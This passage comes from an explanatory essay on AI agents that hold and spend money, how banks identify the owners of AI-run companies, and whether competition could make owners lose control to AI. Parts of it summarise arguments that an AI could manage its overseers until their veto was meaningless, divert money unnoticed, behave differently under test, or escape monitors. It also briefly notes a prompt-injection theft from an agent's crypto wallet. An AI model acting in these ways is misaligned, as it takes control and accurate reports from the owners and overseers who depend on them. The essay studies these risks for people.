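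Votes are even harder to judge. If a poor director at Toland Pumps costs the company 1 percent of its value, and Toland makes up 0.1 percent of Elena's fund, the fund loses 0.001 percent. No client would change managers over that, although the vote may matter a lot to the people who work at Toland.

Competition corrects shared mistakes better in trading than in voting. If many funds' agents misread Toland's report and sell, the price falls, and a manager who reads the report correctly can buy cheaply and profit when the mistake becomes clear. This gives managers a reason to use different models, though a sharp fall may do damage first. But a manager who sees that a shared model is wrong about a vote earns almost nothing by voting the other way with 2 percent of the shares. The bloc still wins, and the manager has paid for research that competitors skipped.

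Investors' reliance on the same advice is also an old problem, and AI could reduce it. When most of the market relied on two proxy advisers, a mistake by either could affect many votes. If JPMorgan and its competitors each develop their own tools, as Braswell and colleagues expect more investors to do, their votes may vary more. Torrenzano fears that JPMorgan is making itself a new gatekeeper, but a tool that guides one manager's votes has less reach than an adviser that guides hundreds of managers.

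How much managers' votes differ will depend on whether their tools use the same underlying model. Ten managers could write ten voting policies and have the same language model read every company's filings. Their policies would still produce different votes on questions of principle, such as whether a chief executive should also chair the board. But if the model missed a director's conflict of interest, all ten might vote for that director. American mutual funds must publish their votes every year, so researchers could test whether managers who share a model vote more alike than they did before. They would also need to know which model each manager uses, which they couldn't learn from the votes alone.

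## Can an AI agent hold and spend money?

A fund manager's AI can choose which shares to buy without being able to withdraw the money, because mutual funds keep their assets with a separate custodian. An AI agent that runs a business needs more access because it has to pay suppliers and refund customers.

An agent can't legally own money, but it can move money if it has a password, a card number or a secret key. Similarly, the bookkeeper at Toland Pumps can send the $80,000 in the firm's checking account anywhere, even though the firm owns it. Lawsuits and prison don't deter software as they deter a bookkeeper, so with an agent the firm has to rely much more on limits it sets before a payment leaves.

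### Three ways to pay

The simplest method is for Ruth Toland to give the agent her own card number. Her bank identified her when she opened the account, and neither the bank nor the shop needs to know that software is making the purchase. If the agent buys the wrong thing, Ruth will probably bear the loss. K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), syndicated from the comparison site Finder, explains that the user is responsible for a trading agent's errors.

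Ruth could instead have a company open an account for the agent's use, with its own cards and limits. The third method is a cryptocurrency wallet. A shared record lists how many coins each address holds, and the network accepts a payment from an address if it is signed with that address's secret key. The network doesn't check whether a person or a program signed it.

| | Identity check | Limits and approvals | Freezing or reversing payments |
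|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own card | The bank identified the owner at the start | Card limit and the bank's fraud checks | The bank can block the card, and the owner can dispute some charges |
| Company account for the agent | The bank identifies the company and people behind it | The owner can set caps and approve each payment | The bank can freeze the account, but a completed wire is hard to recover |
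| Cryptocurrency wallet | None to create one | Only those that someone builds in | Usually impossible, though issuers of some dollar-backed coins can freeze them |

### Bank accounts for agents

Meow, an American financial-technology company, began offering business accounts for AI agents in April 2026. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* reports that no human has to initiate any action, but that by default agents cannot move money on their own. Because Meow isn't a bank, it relies on partners such as Grasshopper Bank, which holds customers' deposits.

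*Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), a walkthrough on Meow's site, shows the agent collecting the company's details and leaving the identity check to a person. Claude asked what kind of company to form, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. In anti-money-laundering law, a beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company. Securities law uses a different test. Crawford then proved the beneficial owner's identity by phone, with a Social Security number, a driver's licence and a selfie.

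Claude did most of the rest. It filed the formation papers in Delaware, applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a tax number and submitted the account application, which the partner bank reviewed. It then issued a card with a $5,000 monthly cap and sent the company's first invoice to a friend of Crawford's, who had agreed to receive it.

Meow advertises that an agent can open a business checking account. The agent can handle the paperwork, but it is not the account's legal holder (Archetype, *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*). The holder is the human or company whose identity the provider has verified. Arvanaghi (2026), in *Business Banking Account for an LLC* on Meow's site, says the identity check takes about five minutes and is the only step that requires a human, "by design, not by limitation".

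Once the account is open, the agent can read the balance and request payments, but the owner must approve each one. This limit is built into the access key, so a forged invoice that fools the agent still can't trigger a payment without the owner's approval. *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026) adds that owners can set daily caps and switch off wire transfers.

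Owners can also turn the approvals off. Arvanaghi describes an optional mode, for customers who accept the risk, in which the agent pays without asking anyone. Daniel Toland handed over his credit decisions in several steps and could have stopped at any of them, but an owner of one of these accounts can go from approving every payment to approving none by changing a setting. The owner can cancel the agent's key just as quickly, but that doesn't recover money the agent has already sent.

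Some of the obstacles agents meet are only faults in new products. Saul, the agent that Bottleneck Labs put in charge of an iPhone app, created a card through Meow but couldn't retrieve its security code because that part of the service was broken. Its login to another card provider then expired, and it signed back in with the wrong email address, which gave it access to an empty wallet. Engineers will presumably fix these faults, so owners can't rely on them as a safeguard.

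### One company for each agent

Meow also encourages owners to form a separate LLC for each agent. *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) mainly argues that an agent with access only to its own company's account can lose only what is in that account. If Toland Pumps has $500,000 in the bank and the parts store's LLC has $20,000, the store's agent can lose at most $20,000.

This works only if the siblings are careful about refilling the account. If the parent company automatically tops it up to $20,000 every morning, an agent that empties it each day can lose $100,000 in a working week. The separation also limits what a cheated customer can collect, which Crawford counts as an advantage.

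Each of these companies has an owner. In Crawford's arrangement, the parent company owns 100 percent of each LLC, and the person who runs the agents owns the parent. An agent runs "its own" LLC but does not own it.

The boldest claim to the contrary comes from ClawBank, a project that sells such services. In May 2026 it announced that its agent Manfred had formed its own company. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes the developer, Justice Conder, saying that to ClawBank's knowledge no AI agent had done this before. *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, reports that Manfred filed the IRS form for a tax number, opened an insured bank account in the LLC's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet.

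Both forms need a human's details. The IRS form requires a "responsible party", which for a private company must be an individual who controls it, and the bank has to identify people too. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a personal blog that otherwise celebrates the event, says that Conder signed as the LLC's legal guarantor. A blog is weak evidence about a contract, but the detail fits what American banks require. Manfred may well have completed every form, as Claude did for Crawford, but the bank account still needed a human's identity.

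### Whom does a bank have to identify?

When a company opens an account, an American bank must identify each individual who owns at least 25 percent of the company. It must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the company, even if nobody owns 25 percent. When one LLC owns another, Arvanaghi notes, the bank traces the ownership until it reaches human beings.

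State law may allow the ownerless companies that Bayern and LoPucki describe, but these rules would make it hard for them to open a bank account honestly. If two LLCs own each other, a bank tracing their ownership never reaches a person, and an LLC with no members has no owner to list on the form. Either kind of company could name a manager, but then a human would again hold a position in it.

For a short time the federal government also collected this information directly. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, led to rules that required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a branch of the Treasury, from January 2024. Court orders interrupted enforcement, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies. That left about 20,000 foreign companies, fewer than one in a thousand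 of those originally covered (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*).

FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It will also delete the information Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would relieve millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. The law firm Butler Snow cautions that the change may not be final. The Act is still in force, so a later Treasury secretary could narrow the exemption, though FinCEN would have to collect the deleted records again.

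The exemption matters less for a software-run company with a bank account, because the bank still has a record of the people behind it. Without a central database, though, an investigator first has to find the right bank. The exemption matters more for an LLC that uses only cryptocurrency. Delaware doesn't ask for members' names when it registers an LLC, so such a company could operate without the state or a bank having a record of its owners.

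The European Union still requires companies to report their beneficial owners, who must be natural persons. Member countries keep this information in central registers. A person can qualify by owning shares or by controlling the company in other ways. If a company cannot identify anyone who qualifies, it must name its senior managers instead. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 sets the usual ownership threshold at 25 percent. The public lost general access to the registers after a 2022 court ruling, but authorities can still use them.

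In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for financial transparency, points out that EU law also requires member countries to let people form private limited companies online. He worries that an AI agent could do this with a false name and a fabricated passport. The reliability of EU company registers depends on identity checks, and the EU has promised guidelines on checking customers remotely by 2027.

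### What should the form say when software is in control?

Suppose Ruth owns all of the parts store's LLC, and an agent makes every decision and pays every bill without her approval. On an American bank's form, Ruth would have to name the person who controls the company. She would correctly name herself, since she can dismiss the agent. But an investigator couldn't tell from the form that she hadn't looked at the store's accounts for a year.

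Replacing her name with the software's would be worse. A form that listed only "Claude" or "GPT" would identify a product that thousands of unrelated firms use, but not who gave the agent its instructions or who could be held responsible for them. The EU's fallback of listing the senior managers has a similar gap if the senior manager is a program.

A better form would still name the human owner, but would also record whether software can make payments without approval and which person can cut off its access. The bank would then know which accounts to watch more closely and whom to call when an agent starts sending invoices to strangers. This information could be out of date within a day, because an owner can change the agent's permissions at any time. But the provider knows the current setting and could report it to the bank automatically.

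Knobel proposes a stricter rule, under which every company would need at least one human who confirms their identity in person and accepts liability if nobody else can be held responsible. Countries could require that person to be a resident. The check would apply again whenever the company changed hands, so an agent couldn't avoid it by buying an existing company. The rule would also apply to companies that own each other. But it would end online formation for everyone, including founders who don't use AI. And people already lend their names to companies for a fee, so some of the verified humans would know nothing about the business. Knobel would address this by making them liable, which should at least raise the fee they charge.

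Fortune (2026) describes a proposed Delaware company form in which an AI agent would manage daily affairs, but a single member would still be responsible for keeping the company adequately funded. That member could be a person or another entity, so a bank might still have to trace the membership through other entities to find a human.

### How an agent gave away 52 million coins

With a cryptocurrency wallet, no bank asks these questions. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde used one to give away coins with a market value of about $450,000. Its operator, pashpashpash, published a detailed account of how it happened, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

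He had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, a social-media account and access to trading, and told it to be itself and have fun. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in its name and sent it 5 percent of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these coins and sending them to people who begged online.

One morning the agent stopped working because the name of a software tool had exceeded a 200-character limit. The operator started a new session, which erased the conversation in which the agent had learned about the strangers' gift, so he told it to catch up by reading its old messages. From these it learned that it gave coins to beggars, but not how many coins it owned. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of coins and checked its balance. It saw 52 million coins, assumed they all came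 from the purchase it had just made, and sent them all, about 1,500 times as much as it had intended.

The agent chose to give money to a stranger and misread the balance. Its operator had allowed it to send any amount without approval, was running an outdated version of its software, and restarted it without checking what information it had. Nobody attacked or tricked the system. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have prevented the loss, even with the same crash and misunderstanding.

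The agent gave up less than the headline figure. SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the recipient sold all the coins for about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers at the quoted price. The operator says that the publicity brought in trading fees and that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. But no one could reverse the transfer, and a firm that accidentally sent its payroll to a stranger would not expect to earn the money back from publicity about the mistake.

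Other losses involve an attacker. In May 2026 an outsider manipulated the AI agents Grok and Bankrbot into sending tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

Chloe (2026), writing about Lobstar Wilde for the news site ChainCatcher, calls for an effective mechanism between an agent's reasoning and the wallet that carries out its decisions. Some new wallets have a version of this. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes one from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in which the agent decides what to pay, while secure hardware keeps the key and signs the transactions. Another, from the payments company MoonPay, sends every transaction to a separate Ledger device for signing. This difference matters if the Ledger device asks a person to confirm each payment. Hardware that signs whatever the agent requests protects the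 key from thieves, but it would also have signed the transaction that sent away Lobstar Wilde's coins.

### A wallet its makers could not open

With most wallets, the people who set up the agent also have the key. Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot with a large following on X, became known for its cryptocurrency holdings, but its founder, Andy Ayrey, arranged the sale of its Fartcoin tokens, according to Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*. A human could sell the tokens regardless of what the chatbot had written about its money.

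The TEE_HEE experiment tried to remove this human access. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how its developers ran an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's administrator cannot see into. The program generated the wallet's key there and never released it. It also changed the passwords of the agent's email and X accounts to ones the developers had never seen. The hardware produced a signed certificate showing which code was running, so outsiders could check this instead of trusting the developers.

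This gave the agent much more exclusive control over its wallet than Lobstar Wilde or Truth Terminal had, but people still wrote its code, set it to post every 30 minutes, and could switch off the machine at any time. They also trusted an outside service to run the language model and pass on its answers faithfully. After seven days, the program would reveal the account passwords to them. If the machine held the only copy of the wallet's key, though, switching it off could have left the coins at an address that no one could use.

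Trusted hardware also has an ordinary commercial use. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* suggests that an owner whose agent runs on a rented server keep the key in trusted hardware, so that someone who breaks into the server can't steal it. The owner could still keep a copy. The same hardware can protect an owner's control or shut the owner out, depending on how its designers set it up.

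### Which barriers would hold?

Approvals and spending caps are the easiest barriers to remove, because they depend on the owner's choices and the provider's defaults. A provider that wanted to attract customers could make full autonomy the standard setting. Websites also choose whether to try to block bots, and a shop that wants agents as customers can let them in.

Banks must identify their customers and face penalties if they don't. An agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing identification, but the regulated exchanges that convert coins into dollars or euros must also identify their customers. An agent that needs to pay rent or wages will therefore usually have to involve an identified person or company.

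In the United States, banks' duty to identify a company's human owners is less secure than their duty to identify the company itself. Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN is legally required to revise the ownership rule for banks now that it has narrowed its own reporting rule. FinCEN still calls collecting this information at account opening an important control. But if the revision went far enough, a bank might have to verify only that an LLC existed.

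Banks now also check customers mainly when they open an account. Ruth could open one for the parts store while she was the LLC's only member, give the agent permission to make payments without approval, and then withdraw from the LLC. American banks must monitor their customers and update their information when the risk warrants it, and a bank that learned of her departure could freeze the account. But the bank would have little reason to ask about it if the store kept selling pump parts and paying the same suppliers.

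## Does competition push firms to hand over control, and can owners take it back?

Ruth Toland left her parts store to its software on purpose. Owners who want to stay in charge could also lose control if rivals that let AI make every decision outgrew firms that kept people involved. They would have to copy those rivals or watch their own firms shrink. How much this matters depends on how large the rivals' advantage is and whether owners who copied them could later take back control.

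### How competition could move control

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of a paper on gradual disempowerment, starts from the claim that companies, governments and culture today broadly produce what people want. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. For example, if Hale had told the workers at Toland Pumps to dump solvent in a river, some might have refused and one might have called the authorities.

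*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper gives little support for this starting point. If companies already serve people badly, people have less to lose. But they could still lose the influence they have, so the rest of the argument doesn't depend on how well companies serve people now.

Next, AI becomes cheaper or better than people at one kind of work after another, including management. Firms that still involve people in decisions then pay more or take longer, and they lose business to firms that don't. An owner may refuse to hand decisions over to AI, but customers can buy elsewhere.

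Human preferences then have less effect on what the economy produces. Suppose Toland makes pumps that irrigate farms and cool data centres. Farms grow food for people who mostly pay for it out of wages. If those wages disappear while AI-run firms need more and more computing, the data centres will outbid the farms, and Toland's software will switch the factory to cooling pumps, even if people want as much irrigation as before. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses of human influence to reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need people could use their wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them.

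None of this requires an AI that seeks power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes humanity losing control gradually through an accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational. Competition may not be necessary either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's power to overrule an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, whatever its goal. It argues that it could therefore be rational for a single system to manage its overseers until their authority had no effect. The argument is theoretical and doesn't show that any existing system behaves this way.

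### How large would the advantage have to be?

Suppose Toland Pumps and a rival start out the same size and reinvest everything they earn. Toland keeps people in its decisions and grows by 5 percent a year, while the rival takes them out and grows faster.

| Rival's yearly growth | Toland's share of the two firms after 10 years | Years until Toland's share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 45% | 116 |
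| 8% | 43% | 78 |
| 20% | 21% | 16 |

With an 8 percent advantage, everyone now working at Toland would have retired long before the firm became marginal, but with a 20 percent advantage most of them would see it happen. The competition argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the advantage, which tests of AI-run businesses have not yet measured.

Suppose Toland has $20 million in capital and spends $400,000 a year, or 2 percent of it, on its five reviewers. A rival that saved this money could grow by 7 percent instead of 5, but only if the reviewers had not been preventing any mistakes. If they prevent $400,000 worth of mistakes a year, the rival gains nothing by removing them.

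Waiting for a person to approve a decision can cost a firm more than that person's wages. An online shop that takes a day to match a competitor's price may lose the sale, while a pump maker can wait a day for a manager to approve a steel order. Competition will therefore probably remove people from some decisions long before others.

Toland would also be using AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. The rival's only advantage over such a team would come from removing the last few people, and that advantage could be small if those people handle the cases that software gets wrong.

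Toland is 63 percent larger after ten years in every row of the table, so its shrinking share doesn't mean it is failing. But the example leaves out price competition, which could be harsher. If the rival could sell a pump for less than Toland spends to make one, Toland might go bankrupt no matter how much it had grown before.

Someone who owned half of each firm would lose nothing when the rival pulled ahead. The rival has human owners too, who could spend its profits as they liked, but a firm that pays out profits also loses ground to competitors that reinvest theirs. If both firms earn 8 percent and the Toland siblings take 3 points in dividends, Toland grows by 5 percent and its share falls to 43 percent, just as if human managers had slowed it down. The fastest-growing firms are those that never pay their owners anything, so a growing part of the economy could consist of profits that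 nobody ever spends on a human need.

### Dependence and the cost of going back

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give another reason why owners might be unable to take back control. They expect AI systems to start with emails and administrative tasks and eventually to run departments and supply chains beyond any person's capacity. Other firms would then need more AI to keep up. People would lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would do more harm as more livelihoods came to depend on them. The paper compares this to the power grid, which no country can shut off without immense harm.

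The power grid also shows that people can depend on something and still control it. A country that could barely survive a month without electricity can still regulate the price of power, replace the company that supplies it or close a coal plant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes dependence and temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining their influence.

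A company's owners can estimate what it would cost to take back control from an AI. Suppose the AI's decisions cost the Toland siblings $200,000 a year compared with those of a good human manager. In the first year, while most of Hale's staff are still there, returning to human management would cost $300,000, which the siblings would recover in eighteen months. Ten years later, they would have to recruit and train a whole department, replace the software and lose some orders, at a cost of $3 million. Recovering that would take fifteen years, so it would be sensible to put up with the AI, and they probably would, even though they would still have every right to remove it.

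The higher cost of switching back also weakens the siblings' bargaining position. Suppose they want any change to pay for itself within five years. In the first year, they would switch back once their losses exceeded $60,000 a year. After ten years, they would tolerate losses of up to $600,000 a year. Below that limit, they would have no good reason to switch back even if the software got worse or its supplier raised the price.

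*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a related process in public institutions. In the model, human expertise declines until rebuilding it is no longer feasible, because the money would have to come from budgets that already favour AI. This takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than observations of real institutions, so they are poor forecasts. The idea that expertise can fall too far to rebuild is more useful, because it suggests that owners should care more about how many people could still do the job than about how many decisions the AI makes.

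Firms can also become locked into an AI that isn't better than people. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that lock-in often comes less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others. If all of Toland's dealers order through AI agents that expect an instant answer, a human sales clerk is at a disadvantage even if her prices are better. Political decisions can also determine which system everyone uses, as when Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" between railway companies in 1846.

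### Would owning the capital be enough?

Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues against people who expect humanity to live comfortably off its investments even if AI does nearly all the work. It compares human investors to the landed aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully. They owned farmland, but the growth came from factories and railways. Millidge expects growth from AI to come from new kinds of assets too, many of them in young companies that ordinary index funds can't buy.

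Millidge also posted *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, where one reader replied that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this average counts only the families that survived revolutions, land reform and conquest. The heirs' wealth is a weak objection anyway, because Millidge expects people to become richer while their share of the economy and their power over it shrink.

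Millidge argues that owners can't keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all of the new value. If 1 percent goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the owners' share shrinks geometrically. The speed depends on whether that 1 percent is taken from total wealth or only from returns. If the owners lost 1 percent of total wealth every year, their share would halve in 69 years. If they lost only 1 percent of an 8 percent yearly return, it would take more than 900 years. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. If AI systems captured half of the owners' return and reinvested all of it, the owners' share would halve in about 18 years.

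The newcomers of the Industrial Revolution, however, could own factories. An AI can't legally own anything, so it could keep its gains only through something like an ownerless LLC or a wallet that nobody else can open. Millidge concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build agents independent of human wishes. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. A LessWrong reader disagreed, arguing that agents able to pursue long-term goals are more valuable to a business. That is probably true, but a business would want the agent to pursue its owner's goals and would have no reason to let it keep the money.

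Others expect today's owners to keep their share or increase it. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out the argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advice, everyone will earn the same return and the distribution of wealth will stay roughly fixed. *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws on economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. On this view, the biggest fortunes would keep growing faster than the rest. The two arguments differ on how unequal people will become, but in both, people still own the capital.

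Neither says who will direct that capital. Millidge argues that managers already have far more practical control than investors and that AI managers would widen this gap. He thinks people could become unable in practice to take back control well before they lost legal ownership.

### What can owners still do?

Suppose an AI has run Toland Pumps for ten years and the siblings, who own 95 percent of the company, want to take back control. They can revoke the AI's access to the bank account and the ordering system the same afternoon. Rockefeller needed months and a costly campaign to remove Colonel Stewart, but software has no allies on the board and no contract that entitles it to severance pay. Running the company the next morning is harder, because somebody has to set prices and answer the dealers. The clerks who knew the dealers have left, and the AI wrote most of the contracts, records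 and computer code in a form that suited its own work.

Another AI could probably read those records much faster than a new human manager. Changing supplier is therefore the siblings' most practical option, provided they have their own copies of everything. If ten years of correspondence and learnt rules exist only on the old supplier's servers, the new system starts with almost nothing. Replacing one AI with another doesn't return the decisions to people, but a supplier that knows the siblings can leave has a reason to serve them well.

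Owners could also sell. This is the easiest option for a small investor, but it doesn't change how the firm is managed. A buyer who acquires the whole firm can change that. If Toland is worth $30 million as the AI runs it and would be worth $40 million under better management, a buyer who pays $33 million makes a profit if rebuilding the staff costs less than $7 million. The more the rebuilding costs, the worse the AI can perform before anyone makes such an offer.

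Withdrawing money works better against a fund than against a company. Savers in a mutual fund can ask for their money back, but Toland's shareholders can't demand their investment back. They can elect directors who pay dividends, or refuse to buy new shares. Refusing has little effect on a firm that finances itself from profits, and Millidge notes that fast-growing businesses have often financed themselves this way.

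As a last resort, the siblings can close the company and sell the foundry and machines, which requires no knowledge of pumps. But if the assets would sell for $12 million and the working business is worth $30 million, they would close it only if they expected the AI to destroy most of that value or cause serious harm. Closing a hospital or a bank would also hurt people who had no part in the decision.

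All these powers are useful only if the siblings learn that something is wrong. If every figure they see comes from the AI, they may never become dissatisfied enough to act. Saul's paid testers could have misled the app's owner in this way. The siblings can protect themselves fairly cheaply by getting statements directly from the bank, hiring someone to count the stock and phoning ten dealers a year. Keeping a few employees who set prices by hand for one week each year would cost more, but it would also show whether anyone can still do it.

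### Haven't managers always posed this problem?

A fair objection is that owners have lived with powerful managers for a century. Managers controlled most of the wealth of America's largest corporations when Gardiner Means studied them, and shareholders still received dividends. Owners also keep what economists call residual rights of control, which let them decide whatever no contract or law has settled, and an AI agent has no such rights of its own.

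The usual remedies for disloyal managers are audits, pay linked to results and competition for the job. Linking pay to results doesn't motivate software, although it may motivate the company that supplies it. Audits could work better on software than on people, because the siblings could copy their agent and test it on a thousand invented dealers, some of them dishonest. No human manager would accept that much testing. An agent that recognised the test might behave differently, but audits of people have the same weakness when employees know about them in advance.

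*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* uses this theory to examine a warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It defines agency rents as what an agent gains because the principal can't watch it perfectly. It interprets Christiano as warning that AI systems could accumulate even rents of ordinary size until they had more influence over the future than people did. An AI system could divert a little money each year for as long as nobody noticed, without retiring as a human manager eventually would.

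Human managers have also always needed other people. Stewart needed thousands of employees to run an oil company, and any of them could refuse an order, talk to a newspaper or quit. A manager who replaced them with AI agents would be free of this restraint, and so would an AI that replaced the manager. The long history of management control is therefore better evidence that owners will still be paid than that their companies will behave well.

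### What happens when AI no longer needs people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, builds a mathematical model of the point at which people stop being needed. Humanity and AI divide a fixed amount of resources, and the model asks when people end up better off than they were before AI existed. An AI that doesn't care about people pays them only for what they contribute. If it could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, the most it would give up for their help is 1 − θ of the resources. If people need a share x to be as well off as before, both sides can gain only while

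θ < 1 − x,

assuming that people will keep working for a share of x or less.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. People then need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as before, so a deal is possible until the AI can produce 80 percent of its output alone. If AI makes resources twenty times as productive, the limit rises to 95 percent. Economic growth therefore reduces the share of resources people need to stay as well off. But once the AI is fully independent, any resources it leaves to people are a loss to it. People then keep their position only if they can harm the AI enough to deter it or if it cares about their welfare.

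Mohseni calculates that if people need a fifth of the resources, the AI would have to give their welfare at least 24 percent of the weight in its decisions when its capability is 1, 76 percent when it is 10 and 97 percent when it is 100. The capability units are arbitrary, so only the upward trend is meaningful. That trend depends on the AI having goals that can always use more resources. If resources became more productive for people as fast as the AI became more capable, the required weight would stop rising well short of 100 percent.

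The model is about humanity as a whole, and the owners of a single company are better off in one important way, because they can replace their AI. But the model's result that people who supply something AI needs have leverage only if the AI can't get it elsewhere applies directly to investors. If ten groups of investors offer an AI-run firm the same amount of money, the firm can take the cheapest offer, and no group can insist on keeping a person in charge. A company that is the only maker of an irreplaceable chip could insist on that, but this would protect everyone else only if the company chose to use its leverage for them.

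### Can AI systems keep one another in check?

Another AI might be able to follow what an AI does even if people can't. A LessWrong reader of Millidge's essay argued that owners with well-aligned AI would have no information disadvantage and would probably keep most of the capital, as if the aristocrats had employed industrialists and workers fully devoted to enriching them.

AI could also help scattered shareholders act together. Suppose better management would add $10 million to a company's value. A shareholder with 0.1 percent would gain only $10,000, so it would make no sense for them to pay $1 million for a campaign to replace the board. If an AI could study the accounts and organise the other shareholders for $5,000, the campaign would be worthwhile.

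*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could spend far more on computing power than most individuals. This advantage is a serious problem where the outcome depends on persuading people. It matters less where a shareholder's AI only has to confirm a fact, such as whether the cash is in the bank, since a company can't add cash to its account by using a larger model.

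The checking AI must also be trustworthy. Claudius's AI manager ran on the same AI model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Mohseni's model shows how such checks could fail across a whole economy. Suppose aligned AI systems leave 20 percent of their resources to people, misaligned ones keep everything, and systems with more resources spread faster. Misaligned systems then die out only if the chance of detection multiplied by the share of resources lost on detection exceeds 20 percent. If monitors detect half of the misaligned systems and take 30 percent of the resources of those they detect, the expected loss is 15 percent and misaligned systems spread. If monitors detect 80 percent and take the same share, the expected loss is 24 percent and misaligned systems die out.

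Detection gets worse if the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch, because some of the monitors will be misaligned too. With an initial detection rate of 80 percent, misaligned systems would take over once they made up more than a sixth of the population. A company can reduce this danger by using another developer's AI as its auditor, as long as the two developers' systems don't share faults. Mohseni also counts a customer's cancellation as a sanction, so competition between suppliers can help if customers notice what is wrong.

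### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose their jobs or influence may strike, vote or sabotage the systems, and in 2023 Hollywood's writers struck partly for rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations were. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

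Resistance might only slow the handover of control. Jedlička's own example of the Luddites suggests this, since their machine-breaking had little lasting direct effect. If a government protected human managers, its country's firms could also lose customers to firms abroad. But many businesses, such as hospitals and building firms, have to operate where their customers are, so a country could keep people in charge of them without losing much trade.

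*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another reply to Kulveit and colleagues, guesses that catastrophes of this kind are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It asks why society couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge. The Toland example suggests one difficulty, since going back was easiest in the first year, when the siblings had the least evidence that anything was wrong.

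The reply also questions whether people should want to keep control. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might make much better decisions, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats all delegation as a loss. But owners who hand over control irreversibly have to be right about both the current AI and every later version of it. If they can take control back, they can get most of the same benefits and still correct a mistake.

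In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader argued that a peaceful loss of human control need not be bad if sophisticated AI systems deserve a share of the future, as children do. Another asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. Millidge himself wants people to keep a monopoly on long-term agency, which would still allow AI agents that strictly follow human instructions.

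*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes the A-corp, accepts that such companies could come to control much of the economy. It relies on politics to protect people, who would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Politics may be necessary because owners acting separately can't solve the problem. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that humanity has no defined seat of authority. Toland does have one, its board, which can dismiss the company's AI. But if the rival keeps its own AI, Toland alone will be at a disadvantage, so the siblings may decide to wait until others go first.

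## Who is liable for an AI-run firm, and which rules could keep people in control?

The Toland siblings would find it easier to take decisions back from their AI if the law made their rival do so too. A law could require people to take part in certain decisions. It could also make owners, directors or suppliers pay for any harm their AI causes, which would give them a reason to watch it. This second approach works only if courts can hold someone liable for harm that no human intended or knew about.

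### A fraud that nobody knew about

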